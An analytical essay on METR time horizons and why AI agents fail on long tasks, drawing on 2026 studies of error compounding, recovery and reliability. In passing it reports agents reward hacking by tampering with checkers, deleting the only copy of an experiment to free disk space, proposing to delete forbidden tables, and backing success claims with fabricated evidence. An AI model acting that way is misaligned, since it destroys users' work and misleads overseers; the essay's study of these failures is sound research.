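Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested this on four measures of ability, including METR's horizon. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of the data, checked how well each one predicted the later part, then added another data point and repeated the test. It judged the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. Testing predictions is stricter than comparing how well curves fit past data, because a flexible curve can fit almost any past data.

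Progress on three of the four measures, including the time horizon, had sped up since 2023. The best predictor for these three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before they answer) and one for other models. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the current rate of growth. Its test doesn't show whether the time horizon now has a shorter but constant doubling time or whether the doubling time is still shrinking.

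METR's November estimate of the doubling time, about 110 days, is mild evidence for a new, steady exponential. If the doubling time had kept shrinking, the estimate would probably have been below the 89 days that METR reported in January for the period since 2024. The two estimates use different tasks, though, and both are very uncertain.

WeirdML V2 was the only measure on which progress didn't speed up. It is a set of unusual machine learning problems in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on this kind of work. The data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a change. Still, the three measures on which progress sped up all consist largely of verifiable programming and mathematics tasks.

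*METR time horizons now 10x year*, written in early 2026, argued that the fast growth would likely slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the computing budget. Companies could expand reinforcement learning many times over in a year while it was a small part of the budget, but they can't keep doing that once it is a large part. The arithmetic seems right, but METR's November figures show no clear slowdown yet.

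### Objections to the measurements

Perhaps the most natural complaint is that calling something a "40-hour task" means little if nobody has timed people doing it. Even in January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Some of its timings come from very few attempts, and it counts only the successful attempts.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with these uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. If METR's times were systematically off by as much as individual people differ, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, because a task that some people fail is harder than the times of those who succeed suggest.

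This pattern follows from measuring the trend on a logarithmic scale. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor too, and the slope of the trend stays the same. The doubling time can change only if the factor varies with task length. That could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises and the public data can't rule out. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and true progress would be faster than METR reports.

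The estimates for long tasks could also err in the other direction. If the real time went up only eightfold whenever METR's figure for task length went up tenfold, the doubling time would be about four months rather than 3.6. If the real time went up only fivefold, the doubling time would be a little over five months, which is still shorter than the original seven. An error would therefore have to get much worse as tasks get longer to explain away the faster growth, but a much smaller error could mean that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 20 hours rather than 40.

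Multiplying a task's length by a given factor need not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult tasks of different lengths are for AI, without assuming METR's straight-line relationship. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes of human time, but outside that range it rose roughly in step with the logarithm of the time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

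Fithian's result implies that the quick doublings of 2024 partly reflect which tasks happened to be within reach, since most of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet crossed the easy stretch. It also weakens claims such as Understanding AI's that GPT-5 could do tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could. That figure is just the ratio of two task lengths, three hours and two seconds. The result doesn't explain the growth since mid-2025, because by then the leading models were well past 30 minutes and each doubling required about as much improvement as the one before.

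The people METR timed were also new to the work. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and says its times probably overstate what an expert would need in their day-to-day job. An agent with a one-week horizon can thus do roughly what a newcomer does in a week, which an employee who knows the code might finish much sooner. For a company deciding whether to replace that employee, METR's horizon is too long. The distortion probably shrinks on longer tasks, since a newcomer who needs the first day to learn the code spends most of an eight-hour task on that but only a fifth of a 40-hour one. If so, it inflates short horizons more than long ones, and the real trend is slightly steeper than the measured one.

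Other critics say that the benchmark rewards what AI companies train for. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the range of lengths that mattered for leading models at the time contained only 14 tasks, most of them cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning problems. A developer could buy training data for both, and one or two extra successes would noticeably raise its model's horizon. The article doesn't accuse any company of doing this to raise its score, since companies have other reasons to want models that are good at such work. It concludes that the trend is unlikely to hold for tasks that companies don't target.

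That objection is stronger against the exact horizons than against the general picture. Cotra notes that by early 2026 agents had done some well-specified software projects outside METR's set that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler. The results were imperfect but better than a naive reading of the agents' horizons would have suggested. These were all programming projects, though, so the doubt about other fields remains.

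METR has found that time horizons in other fields grow at similar exponential rates but differ widely in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model with a 40-hour horizon in programming could have a horizon of minutes in another job. The similar growth rates support the case for short timelines, since a field that is far behind could reach programming's current level in a few years. But METR can only measure fields where someone has found a way to score the work, and those may be the fields where training helps most.

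Models can also cheat by reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the program that checks their work. METR searches its runs for this with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people then review the suspicious ones and correct the scores. Any cheating they miss makes the measured horizon too long, and longer runs give reviewers more to search through.

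The hardest objection to answer is that METR's tasks are too tidy. The original paper describes 16 ways a task can be messy. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* lists some of them, including mistakes the agent cannot undo, limited resources that every attempt uses up, and the lack of an easy way to measure success. Agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, METR found that agents also did substantially worse when it judged their results as a whole instead of scoring them automatically.

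Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to estimate the difference between time horizons on METR's scale and on companies' internal tasks, using figures that OpenAI and Google had published. At 80% success, the horizon was about 16 minutes on OpenAI's tasks, after an adjustment, and nine minutes on Google's. Estimates for the same models on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly nine hours and six hours.

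Those multiples are probably less reliable than they look. Naam didn't have METR measurements for these models, and instead converted their scores on a general index of ability into time horizons. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, a criticism Naam discusses in an addendum. If 15% of the tasks that employees give an agent are impossible as stated, the agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR removes broken tasks from its set, but nobody screens the tasks in an office this way. Even so, only a large error could turn nine hours into 16 minutes, so a good part of the gap is likely real.

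## Why small error rates may or may not rule out long work

The gap between 50% and 80% horizons is a clue to how agents fail. In the simplest theory, a long task is a chain of steps and one bad step ruins it. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step, it finishes the 100-step task 90% of the time and the 1,000-step task 37% of the time.

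LeCun used this arithmetic to argue against language models. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. In LeCun's 2023 version, which *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) recounts, every token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The underlying worry, which predates LeCun's version, is that models train on correct text but in use have to continue from their own imperfect output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

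LeCun's slide, as quoted by PPC Land, includes the condition "assuming independence of errors". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, adds that the formula also assumes a constant error rate and a model that never recovers from an error. If the per-token error rate e is 1%, half of all answers would be wrong by about 70 tokens, and if e is 0.1%, by about 700. Agents now write far more than that. For an agent that writes 100,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time, the formula requires e to be around seven in a million. It seems more likely that most bad tokens aren't fatal, so the argument works better for larger steps than for single tokens.

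### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea to METR's data and measured length in human working time. His model has a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of a fatal error in the next minute of the task, given none so far, is always the same. Success then falls off like radioactive decay:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

Here t is the length of the task and T₅₀ is the agent's 50% horizon, which is also its half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

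The model also determines the horizon at every other success rate. Setting S(t) to q and taking logarithms gives t/T₅₀ = ln q / ln 0.5. This ratio is 0.32 for q = 0.8, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For q = 0.99 it is 0.0145, or about 1/69. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, roughly METR's figure for the best models in November 2026, would have an 80% horizon of 13 hours and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes.

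If horizons keep doubling, the model implies that small error rates will delay week-long unsupervised work but not rule it out. Going from 35 minutes to 40 hours takes 6.1 doublings. At the old rate of one every seven months, that would take three and a half years. At METR's November rate of one every 3.6 months, it would take about 22 months, which would put 99% success on week-long tasks in autumn 2028.

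### Testing the model on Claude Opus 4.6

When Ord wrote, the best AI model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the half-life model fitted it well. The half-life model fits later AI models less well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* collects METR's figures for these later models, including a correction from March 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon the half-life model predicts | 80% horizon METR reports |
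|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 1.6 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 1.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 3.9 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 2.1 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 1.8 hours | 54 minutes |
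| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 5.6 hours | 3.1 hours |

The prediction is furthest off for Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon is less than a third of the predicted length. Every miss is in the same direction, which is hard to attribute to chance, but the models mostly attempted the same tasks, so the misses aren't independent.

METR's curve is part of the explanation. In a January post on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) warned that the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement, since it comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. That curve has to approach 100% success on very short tasks, so a few failures on easy ones flatten all of it. In a March analysis, METR (2026) counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The half-life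 model predicts an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours when the 50% horizon is nine, so most of the gap between the prediction and the measurement disappears.

Opus 4.6 did fail some of those easy tasks, though, and an employer would care about that. The exercise suggests that some of its failures are slips that have little to do with task length. Errors in METR's estimates of task length matter too. After a rough adjustment for them, METR's figures for Opus 4.6 were 7.6 hours at a 50% success rate and 76 minutes at 80%. The half-life model would predict about twice as long at 80%.

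Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of two hours on half of all tasks and 200 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is just under ten hours. The half-life model would predict an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours, but the true figure is about an hour and a half, because the agent often fails the hard tasks even when they are short. So the model fails for the whole set even though the hazard is constant on each task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote, and it fits GPT-5's uneven results on tasks near its horizon.

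Researchers dispute how much the mix of difficulties matters. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) modelled difficulty separately from length and concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. METR staff replied that their curve already reflects the spread in difficulty, at least roughly. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models, partly because he treated guessed task lengths separately from timed ones. Because these two careful analyses fall on opposite sides of METR's figure, the 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 is best read as between several minutes and a few hours.

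### A hazard that falls

Ord has since given up the constant hazard. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who had added one parameter, k:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T₅₀)^k)

This is the half-life model when k = 1, but when k is below 1 the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated a k below 1 for every AI model, with values clustered around 0.6 and little change as models improved. The estimate for people was about 0.37. With k = 0.6, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 1.8 hours for Opus 4.6, much closer to METR's figure. A k of about 0.5 would match it.

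For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard raises the success rate on tasks longer than that horizon and lowers it on shorter ones, compared with a constant hazard. On a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with k = 0.6 succeeds about 6% of the time, compared with 0.1% under a constant hazard. A person with the same 50% horizon and k = 0.37 would succeed about 20% of the time. But for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, changing from a constant hazard to k = 0.6 lowers the 99% horizon from 35 minutes to about two. To reach 99% success on 40-hour tasks, the agent's horizon would then have to double ten times instead of six, which would take about three years at METR's November rate.

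That last calculation deserves little weight, because Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well but differ at very high success rates. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and METR estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each range of lengths.

It also isn't clear that agents become more reliable as a run goes on. In the example with two kinds of task, the hazard falls across the set only because most of the hard tasks have failed by the later hours, leaving mostly easy ones. The human figure has a similar problem because METR pooled people of different skill levels. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found that the error rate rose within single runs, though it tested older, mostly smaller models on synthetic tasks.

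### What changes when agents repair their mistakes

People make plenty of mistakes in a month's work and fix most of them. Suppose that each step has a 1% chance of taking an agent off track if it is on track, and a 10% chance of bringing it back if it is off track. Let x be the long-run chance that the agent is on track. Departures and returns have to balance, so 0.01x = 0.10(1 − x), which gives x = 0.10/0.11, or about 91%. This chance is the same after a thousand steps or a million. Without repair, 37% of runs would still be on track after 100 steps and almost none after 1,000.

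Miranda proposes a two-state chain like this as an alternative to LeCun's formula. An agent can recover when it gets a signal that it has gone wrong, such as a failed test or an error from a proof checker. The algebra of compounding errors is correct either way, so the dispute is over which model describes real agents.

The 91% is the chance that the agent is on track at the end, not the chance that it never went off track. Over 1,000 steps, this agent goes off track about nine times, for ten steps on average. That is fine if it was writing code that it later corrects, but not if it was emailing clients, because it can't take back what it sent.

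Irreversible mistakes bring back the exponential decline. If one error in ten is permanent and the agent can repair the rest as before, its half-life is about 760 steps, compared with 69 without any repair. Repair therefore increases the length elevenfold, and the rate of permanent errors limits any further gain. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent then finished the job, and the benchmark scored the run as a success.

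Repair also requires the agent to notice the mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. In 72% of the 95 failed runs in the study, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and a sample of failures can't show how often agents recover, but the results suggest that agents often fail to repair mistakes because they don't pay attention to evidence they already have.

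Rahman and colleagues measured recovery in 2,518 runs by Claude, GPT, Gemini and other models. After their first mistake, agents went on to solve the task only 30.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of cases they never detected the error. If about 20 steps remained after the typical first mistake, the chance of recovery was roughly 2% per step. At that rate, the agent in the example would be on track two-thirds of the time, not 91%. This estimate is probably a bit low, because the study counted only mistakes that took the agent off any path to a solution.

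The same study found that a wrong step makes the next one 11 to 14 times likelier to be wrong. An agent can still succeed at a long task if it gets back on track soon enough. In the chain with 91% success, for example, being off track makes the agent 90 times likelier to be off track at the next step.

Recovery seems to depend heavily on feedback. The coding agents in Rahman and colleagues' study often missed their own mistakes but recovered because the environment exposed them, while agents operating a computer noticed more of theirs but stayed stuck. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival simulation, most agents eventually got past explicit error messages but neglected steps that no message told them to take. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (October 2026) tested agents on long office-style workflows that gave no hints, and found that GPT-5.5 rescued only 21.7% of its own failing runs and Claude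 Opus 4.8 only 23.7%.

The chance of recovery may not stay constant either. *SkillHorizon* (2026) reports that agents fixed a failed goal within seven further checks 87.9% of the time on its smallest workloads but 73.0% on workloads about 16 times larger. The decline is modest for such a large increase, but it means the 91% wouldn't hold for runs of every length.

Frequent checks can limit much of the damage from errors. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes an agent for computer simulations that verifies each step before building on it. These checks caught 87% of faults in the step where they arose. Both of the agent's failed runs involved a fault that the check on that step had missed.

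### Small gains per step, and errors that breed errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that, because errors compound, small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. If a model doesn't correct its errors and gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is ln s / ln p. At s = 0.5, raising p from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the run from 69 steps to 693, but raises the score on a single-step test by less than one percentage point. Someone who watches only short benchmarks can therefore conclude that progress has stalled while the length of feasible tasks is growing tenfold. Each doubling of task length requires halving the error rate, which adds fewer points to the single-step score each time.

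They then tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to numbers. In each turn they supplied a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

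Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 did well with a long, correct record, but despite their size they did worse when the record was full of mistakes. For such models, even the formula pⁿ is too optimistic, because p falls after each error.

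Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they worked out each turn afresh. A separate test measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one error per 10,000 steps.

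This is good evidence that language models don't have to fail after a few dozen steps. It's much weaker evidence about month-long projects, where a model that can add 2,000 numbers correctly may still spend 81 turns waiting for the wrong colleague. Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient, because real agents also choose among many actions and can't always tell which one was correct.

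### What success rate a job needs

How reliable an agent has to be depends mostly on how long it takes to find out whether it failed. Suppose a job takes a person H hours and checking the agent's result takes c hours. The check catches every failure, and after a failure the person does the job from scratch. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the person spends c + (1 − p)H hours on average, so using the agent saves time whenever p is greater than c/H.

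Suppose an agent succeeds half the time at a 40-hour job, and a person checks its work and redoes the job when it fails. If checking takes four hours, the person spends 24 hours on average instead of 40, and any success rate above 10% would save time. If checking takes 30 hours, the average is 50 hours, and the agent would have to succeed more than 75% of the time to save any.

When results are easy to check, it is also practical to run the agent several times. Five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would include at least one success 97% of the time. The gain is smaller in practice because attempts aren't independent, and agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to pick the best of several runs, which raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on computer-terminal tasks but only from 50.1% to 53.2% on biological data analysis.

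When work is too expensive to check, someone has to accept it unchecked. If an undetected failure does as much damage as L hours of work are worth, the agent is worth using only if (1 − p)L is less than H. If a failure does 50 times as much damage as the job is worth, the success rate must therefore be above 98%. METR's January post also gives 98% or more for some tasks where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify. The true threshold is a little lower, since people fail at such jobs too.

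An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would reach 98% reliability only on tasks of up to about 70 minutes if its hazard is constant, or about seven minutes if k is 0.6. It could still be well worth using on a week-long programming job with good tests.

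## Experiments on how agents fail as tasks lengthen

A success rate doesn't show why runs failed. In 2026 several research groups studied this, either by giving agents longer versions of the same kinds of task or by reading failed runs step by step.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, separates three meanings of "long" that researchers often confuse: the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, and whether a system keeps information from one step or session to the next. An agent with a short context window can finish a thousand-step task if its scaffold summarises well, and a model with an enormous context window may still keep nothing from one job to the next. Most experiments change more than one of these properties at a time, which makes it hard to tell what caused a failure.

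### How success falls with length

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, built a benchmark called HORIZON. They defined a task's length as the fewest actions needed to complete it, so buying headphones is an eight-step task if eight clicks are enough, even if an agent makes 50. They lengthened operating-system and database tasks by inserting necessary extra steps, and web and simulated-robot tasks by joining several tasks into one. Over more than 3,100 runs with versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, success rates held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped steeply. The steep drop came after very few additions on web tasks, and later on operating-system and database tasks. Some of that drop would occur even if longer tasks caused no new kinds of error, because the risk of failure at each step compounds.

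Wang, Bai and colleagues also used a language model to sort the failed runs into seven types, and concluded that planning errors and forgetting come to dominate as tasks lengthen. Both were common, but the main text breaks the failures down by domain, with all task lengths pooled. This is better evidence that long tasks often fail in these ways than that the share of such failures rises with length. The researchers checked the model's sorting against human labels on only 40 runs.

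The decline also depends a lot on the kind of work. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks, three times with each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 runs in total. The tasks ranged from under five minutes of human time to over two hours. Average single-attempt success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. The average score with credit for partial completion fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks that take a person equally long need 15 to 25. Human working time, the unit of METR's time horizon, is therefore only a rough guide to how many chances an agent has to go wrong.

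The ranking of models also changed as tasks lengthened. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B scored 76% and 75% on the shortest tasks, but 34% and 55% on the longest. GLM-4.5 Air fell from first to fourth, though its lead on short tasks was well within the margin of error. Khanal and colleagues describe this as a gap between capability and reliability, but they ranked models by success on long tasks, not by consistency across repeated attempts. A more modest conclusion is that success on short tasks is a poor guide to success on long ones.

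### Whether agents get worse during a run

Mittal's finding that error rates rise within runs is based on 10,664 runs by nine older or smaller models on four kinds of synthetic task. In one kind, the agent had to follow a chain of hidden links, inspecting each one to reveal the next. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time when the chain had two links, but no model succeeded more than a third of the time when it had 16, and GPT-4o-mini succeeded 7% of the time. These rates are noisy, since all the reported rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attempts for each.

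Across the longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Part of this drop probably comes from earlier mistakes being carried forward, rather than from a rising hazard rate. In three of the four kinds of task, the model had to reuse an earlier result, such as an account balance, and one wrong balance can make every later one wrong even if the later arithmetic is correct. Rahman and colleagues found something similar when they labelled individual steps in software and computer-use runs. New mistakes made up 58% of all mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last, and the rest followed from earlier ones.

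(Mittal also projects success on well-known benchmarks, and those projections are best ignored. With the stated average reliability of 0.61 per step, the formula in the paper gives 2% success on an eight-step task, but the paper reports 42%.)

Mittal tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the amount of text. One version kept the number of operations the same but gave the model a shortened history. Success fell faster with each doubling of the number of operations than in the ordinary version, although a shorter history should have helped if long text were the problem. Another version put all the operations into a single prompt, and success started lower but declined at about the same rate as in the ordinary version. At least on these tasks, the number of dependent steps seems to matter more than the amount of text.

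Models can also fail when the steps don't depend on each other. Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026), in *Staying on Task*, gave seven open models long files and asked them to apply one small operation to every row, such as sorting a short list. Each model processed 1,440 files. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by 62.8% as the combined length of input and output grew from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, got 91% of items right at the shortest length and 55% at the longest. It completed 41 of the 240 longest files without an error.

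In the sorting task, the models often kept producing properly sorted lists long after they had stopped copying the right items. They could still sort but had lost track of their position in the file. Without row numbers, accuracy on the longest files fell by about 65% for both sorting and looking up values.

### A failed run, step by step

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs on command-line tasks by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three scaffolds. 1,184 of the runs failed. In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository, a folder whose history Git records.

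1. At step 2, the agent ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command left the agent in the wrong folder but printed no error, and the agent took the silence as success.
2. At step 6, it tried to set up a branch in Git, again saw no output, and began to build the site. The annotators placed the point of no return here, because the agent never questioned its location again.
3. From step 7 to step 22, it wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. None of these steps produced an error.
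4. At step 23, it asked Git to record the files, and Git replied that the folder was not a repository. This was the first visible sign of trouble, 21 steps after the mistake.

Nothing in the run was beyond GPT-5's ability. Running `git status` after step 2 would have exposed the mistake at once. The annotators applied the label "point of no return" in hindsight, since an agent at step 23 could presumably still have moved the finished pages into the repository.

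Half of the failed runs had gone decisively wrong by step 7, but visible signs typically appeared only around step 16. The median length was 27 steps. The most common cause, at 31%, was acting on an unchecked assumption. In 58% of the failures, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it, while in 33% it lacked the knowledge or skill.

Wang, Wen and colleagues traced a longer failure with much the same structure, the run in which an agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner". The run took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only the renaming and the message to the wrong colleague changed anything outside the agent. The agent first went wrong when it renamed an account instead of searching the staff directory. The message then led it to believe, falsely, that it had asked Alex. As a result, it spent most of the run waiting. This is a problem for any study that counts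 an agent's steps, since a run may be long because it has already failed.

In the largest group of runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through. A single early mistake doesn't explain every failure, however. Rahman and colleagues found that in about 43% of failed runs, problems built up gradually with no single turning point.

### Lost constraints, false beliefs and loops

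Agents sometimes lose track of a constraint that is still in the context window, so a larger window wouldn't fix the problem. HORIZON's examples include a shopping agent that set a filter for new items and, many pages later, put a refurbished one in the cart. In another, a user said never to touch the payments tables, but the agent later proposed deleting part of them during a clean-up step. In Zhao and colleagues' study, ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement caused 15% of the failures.

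False beliefs are harder to remove once an agent has written them into a plan or a sheet of facts, because later steps treat them as settled. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that agents kept and reused wrong information in 74 of 95 failed runs. In 25 of the runs, the original error was a fabrication, such as a lookup result or a check that never happened. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the wrong information. Typically the agent made a new plan and changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

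This limits one popular remedy, saving the agent's state regularly and going back to an earlier copy after a failure. By the study's estimate, that would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the brief or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it.

Summaries create a different problem because the scaffold has to shorten the record before it is clear which details will matter. In one HORIZON example, an agent scrolling through a project's list of contributors lost the earlier counts when its history outgrew the context window. A summary can also keep a decision but drop the reason for it, which makes the decision harder to revise.

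Khanal and colleagues tested a scaffold that let the agent save notes and added all of them to the prompt on every turn. No model did better with it on the longer tasks. They count six models as worse and four as unchanged, although two of the six lost only 0.03 points, the same as a model they count as unchanged. The other four had clear losses, the largest being 0.14 for Kimi K2.5. Each run also had a limit on steps and on input text, so writing and rereading notes left the agent less of both for the task. The experiment is good evidence against a simple notepad under tight limits, but much weaker evidence against memory files in general.

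After the point of no return, the agent mainly kept repairing the wrong problem in 24% of the failed runs in Zhao and colleagues' study, and mainly repeated the same approach in 15%. These two kinds of loop accounted for 68% of all the wasted steps. Successful repairs took a median of five steps, so a scaffold could reasonably interrupt an agent that has spent twenty steps fixing the same thing.

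Khanal and colleagues tried to detect breakdowns automatically and reported "meltdowns" in 19% of DeepSeek V3's longest runs. In practice, their measure flags a run when the agent uses about four different tools within five or six calls. It could therefore flag ordinary work, and it would miss an agent stuck repeating one call.

### Early claims of success

Claiming success too early is the most worrying habit for anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent backed a claim of success with fabricated evidence. Most of the fabrication (84%) began at or after the point of no return, so it was usually a response to failure rather than the cause. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a checking agent that noted some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

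Even without fabrication, a failed run can look fine at the end. Rahman and colleagues found that 84% of failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that was correct in itself. They then asked six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in each run. The best result was 27% on software runs and 32% on computer-use runs. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 monitor runs in progress. Even when given the task's requirements, it caught only 29% of the runs that could no longer be recovered. Without an automated test, a person may have to read the whole run closely to find a hidden error.

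Errors alone don't separate successful runs from failed ones. In Zhao and colleagues' study, 71% of the successful runs contained at least one error that the agent fixed. Signs of trouble appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one of them in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed runs before the point of no return. Part of that gap comes from the hindsight labels, which leave failed runs less time in which a response could count, but the rest probably reflects a real difference in how often agents respond.

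### Whether reliability rises with capability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use "reliability" more broadly than to mean a high success rate. They borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering and divide it into four dimensions:

- Consistency: the agent gets the same result when it runs the same task again.
- Robustness: it copes with failed tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
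- Predictability: its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and is higher on tasks it gets right.
- Safety: it rarely breaks rules, and does little damage when it does.

The researchers tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 165 general-assistant problems and 26 customer-service cases. Each agent attempted each task five times. Over two years of releases, overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on customer service and almost none on the assistant problems. Safety, which the overall score leaves out, improved, with newer models breaking far fewer rules. The models' stated confidence also became more accurate. Most models coped well with failed tools, but many still did worse when the researchers merely rephrased the request. Consistency barely improved, and small models were often at least as consistent as large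 ones.

The definition of consistency explains some of this. The score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails therefore scores 1, and a model that goes from never solving a task to solving it three times in five sees its consistency on that task fall from 1 to 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure to be independent of success, so slow progress on their scale is compatible with fast progress in how often agents succeed. In METR's figures, success at the stricter 80% standard rose quickly, though more slowly than at 50%. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the 80% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 50% horizon nearly eighteenfold.

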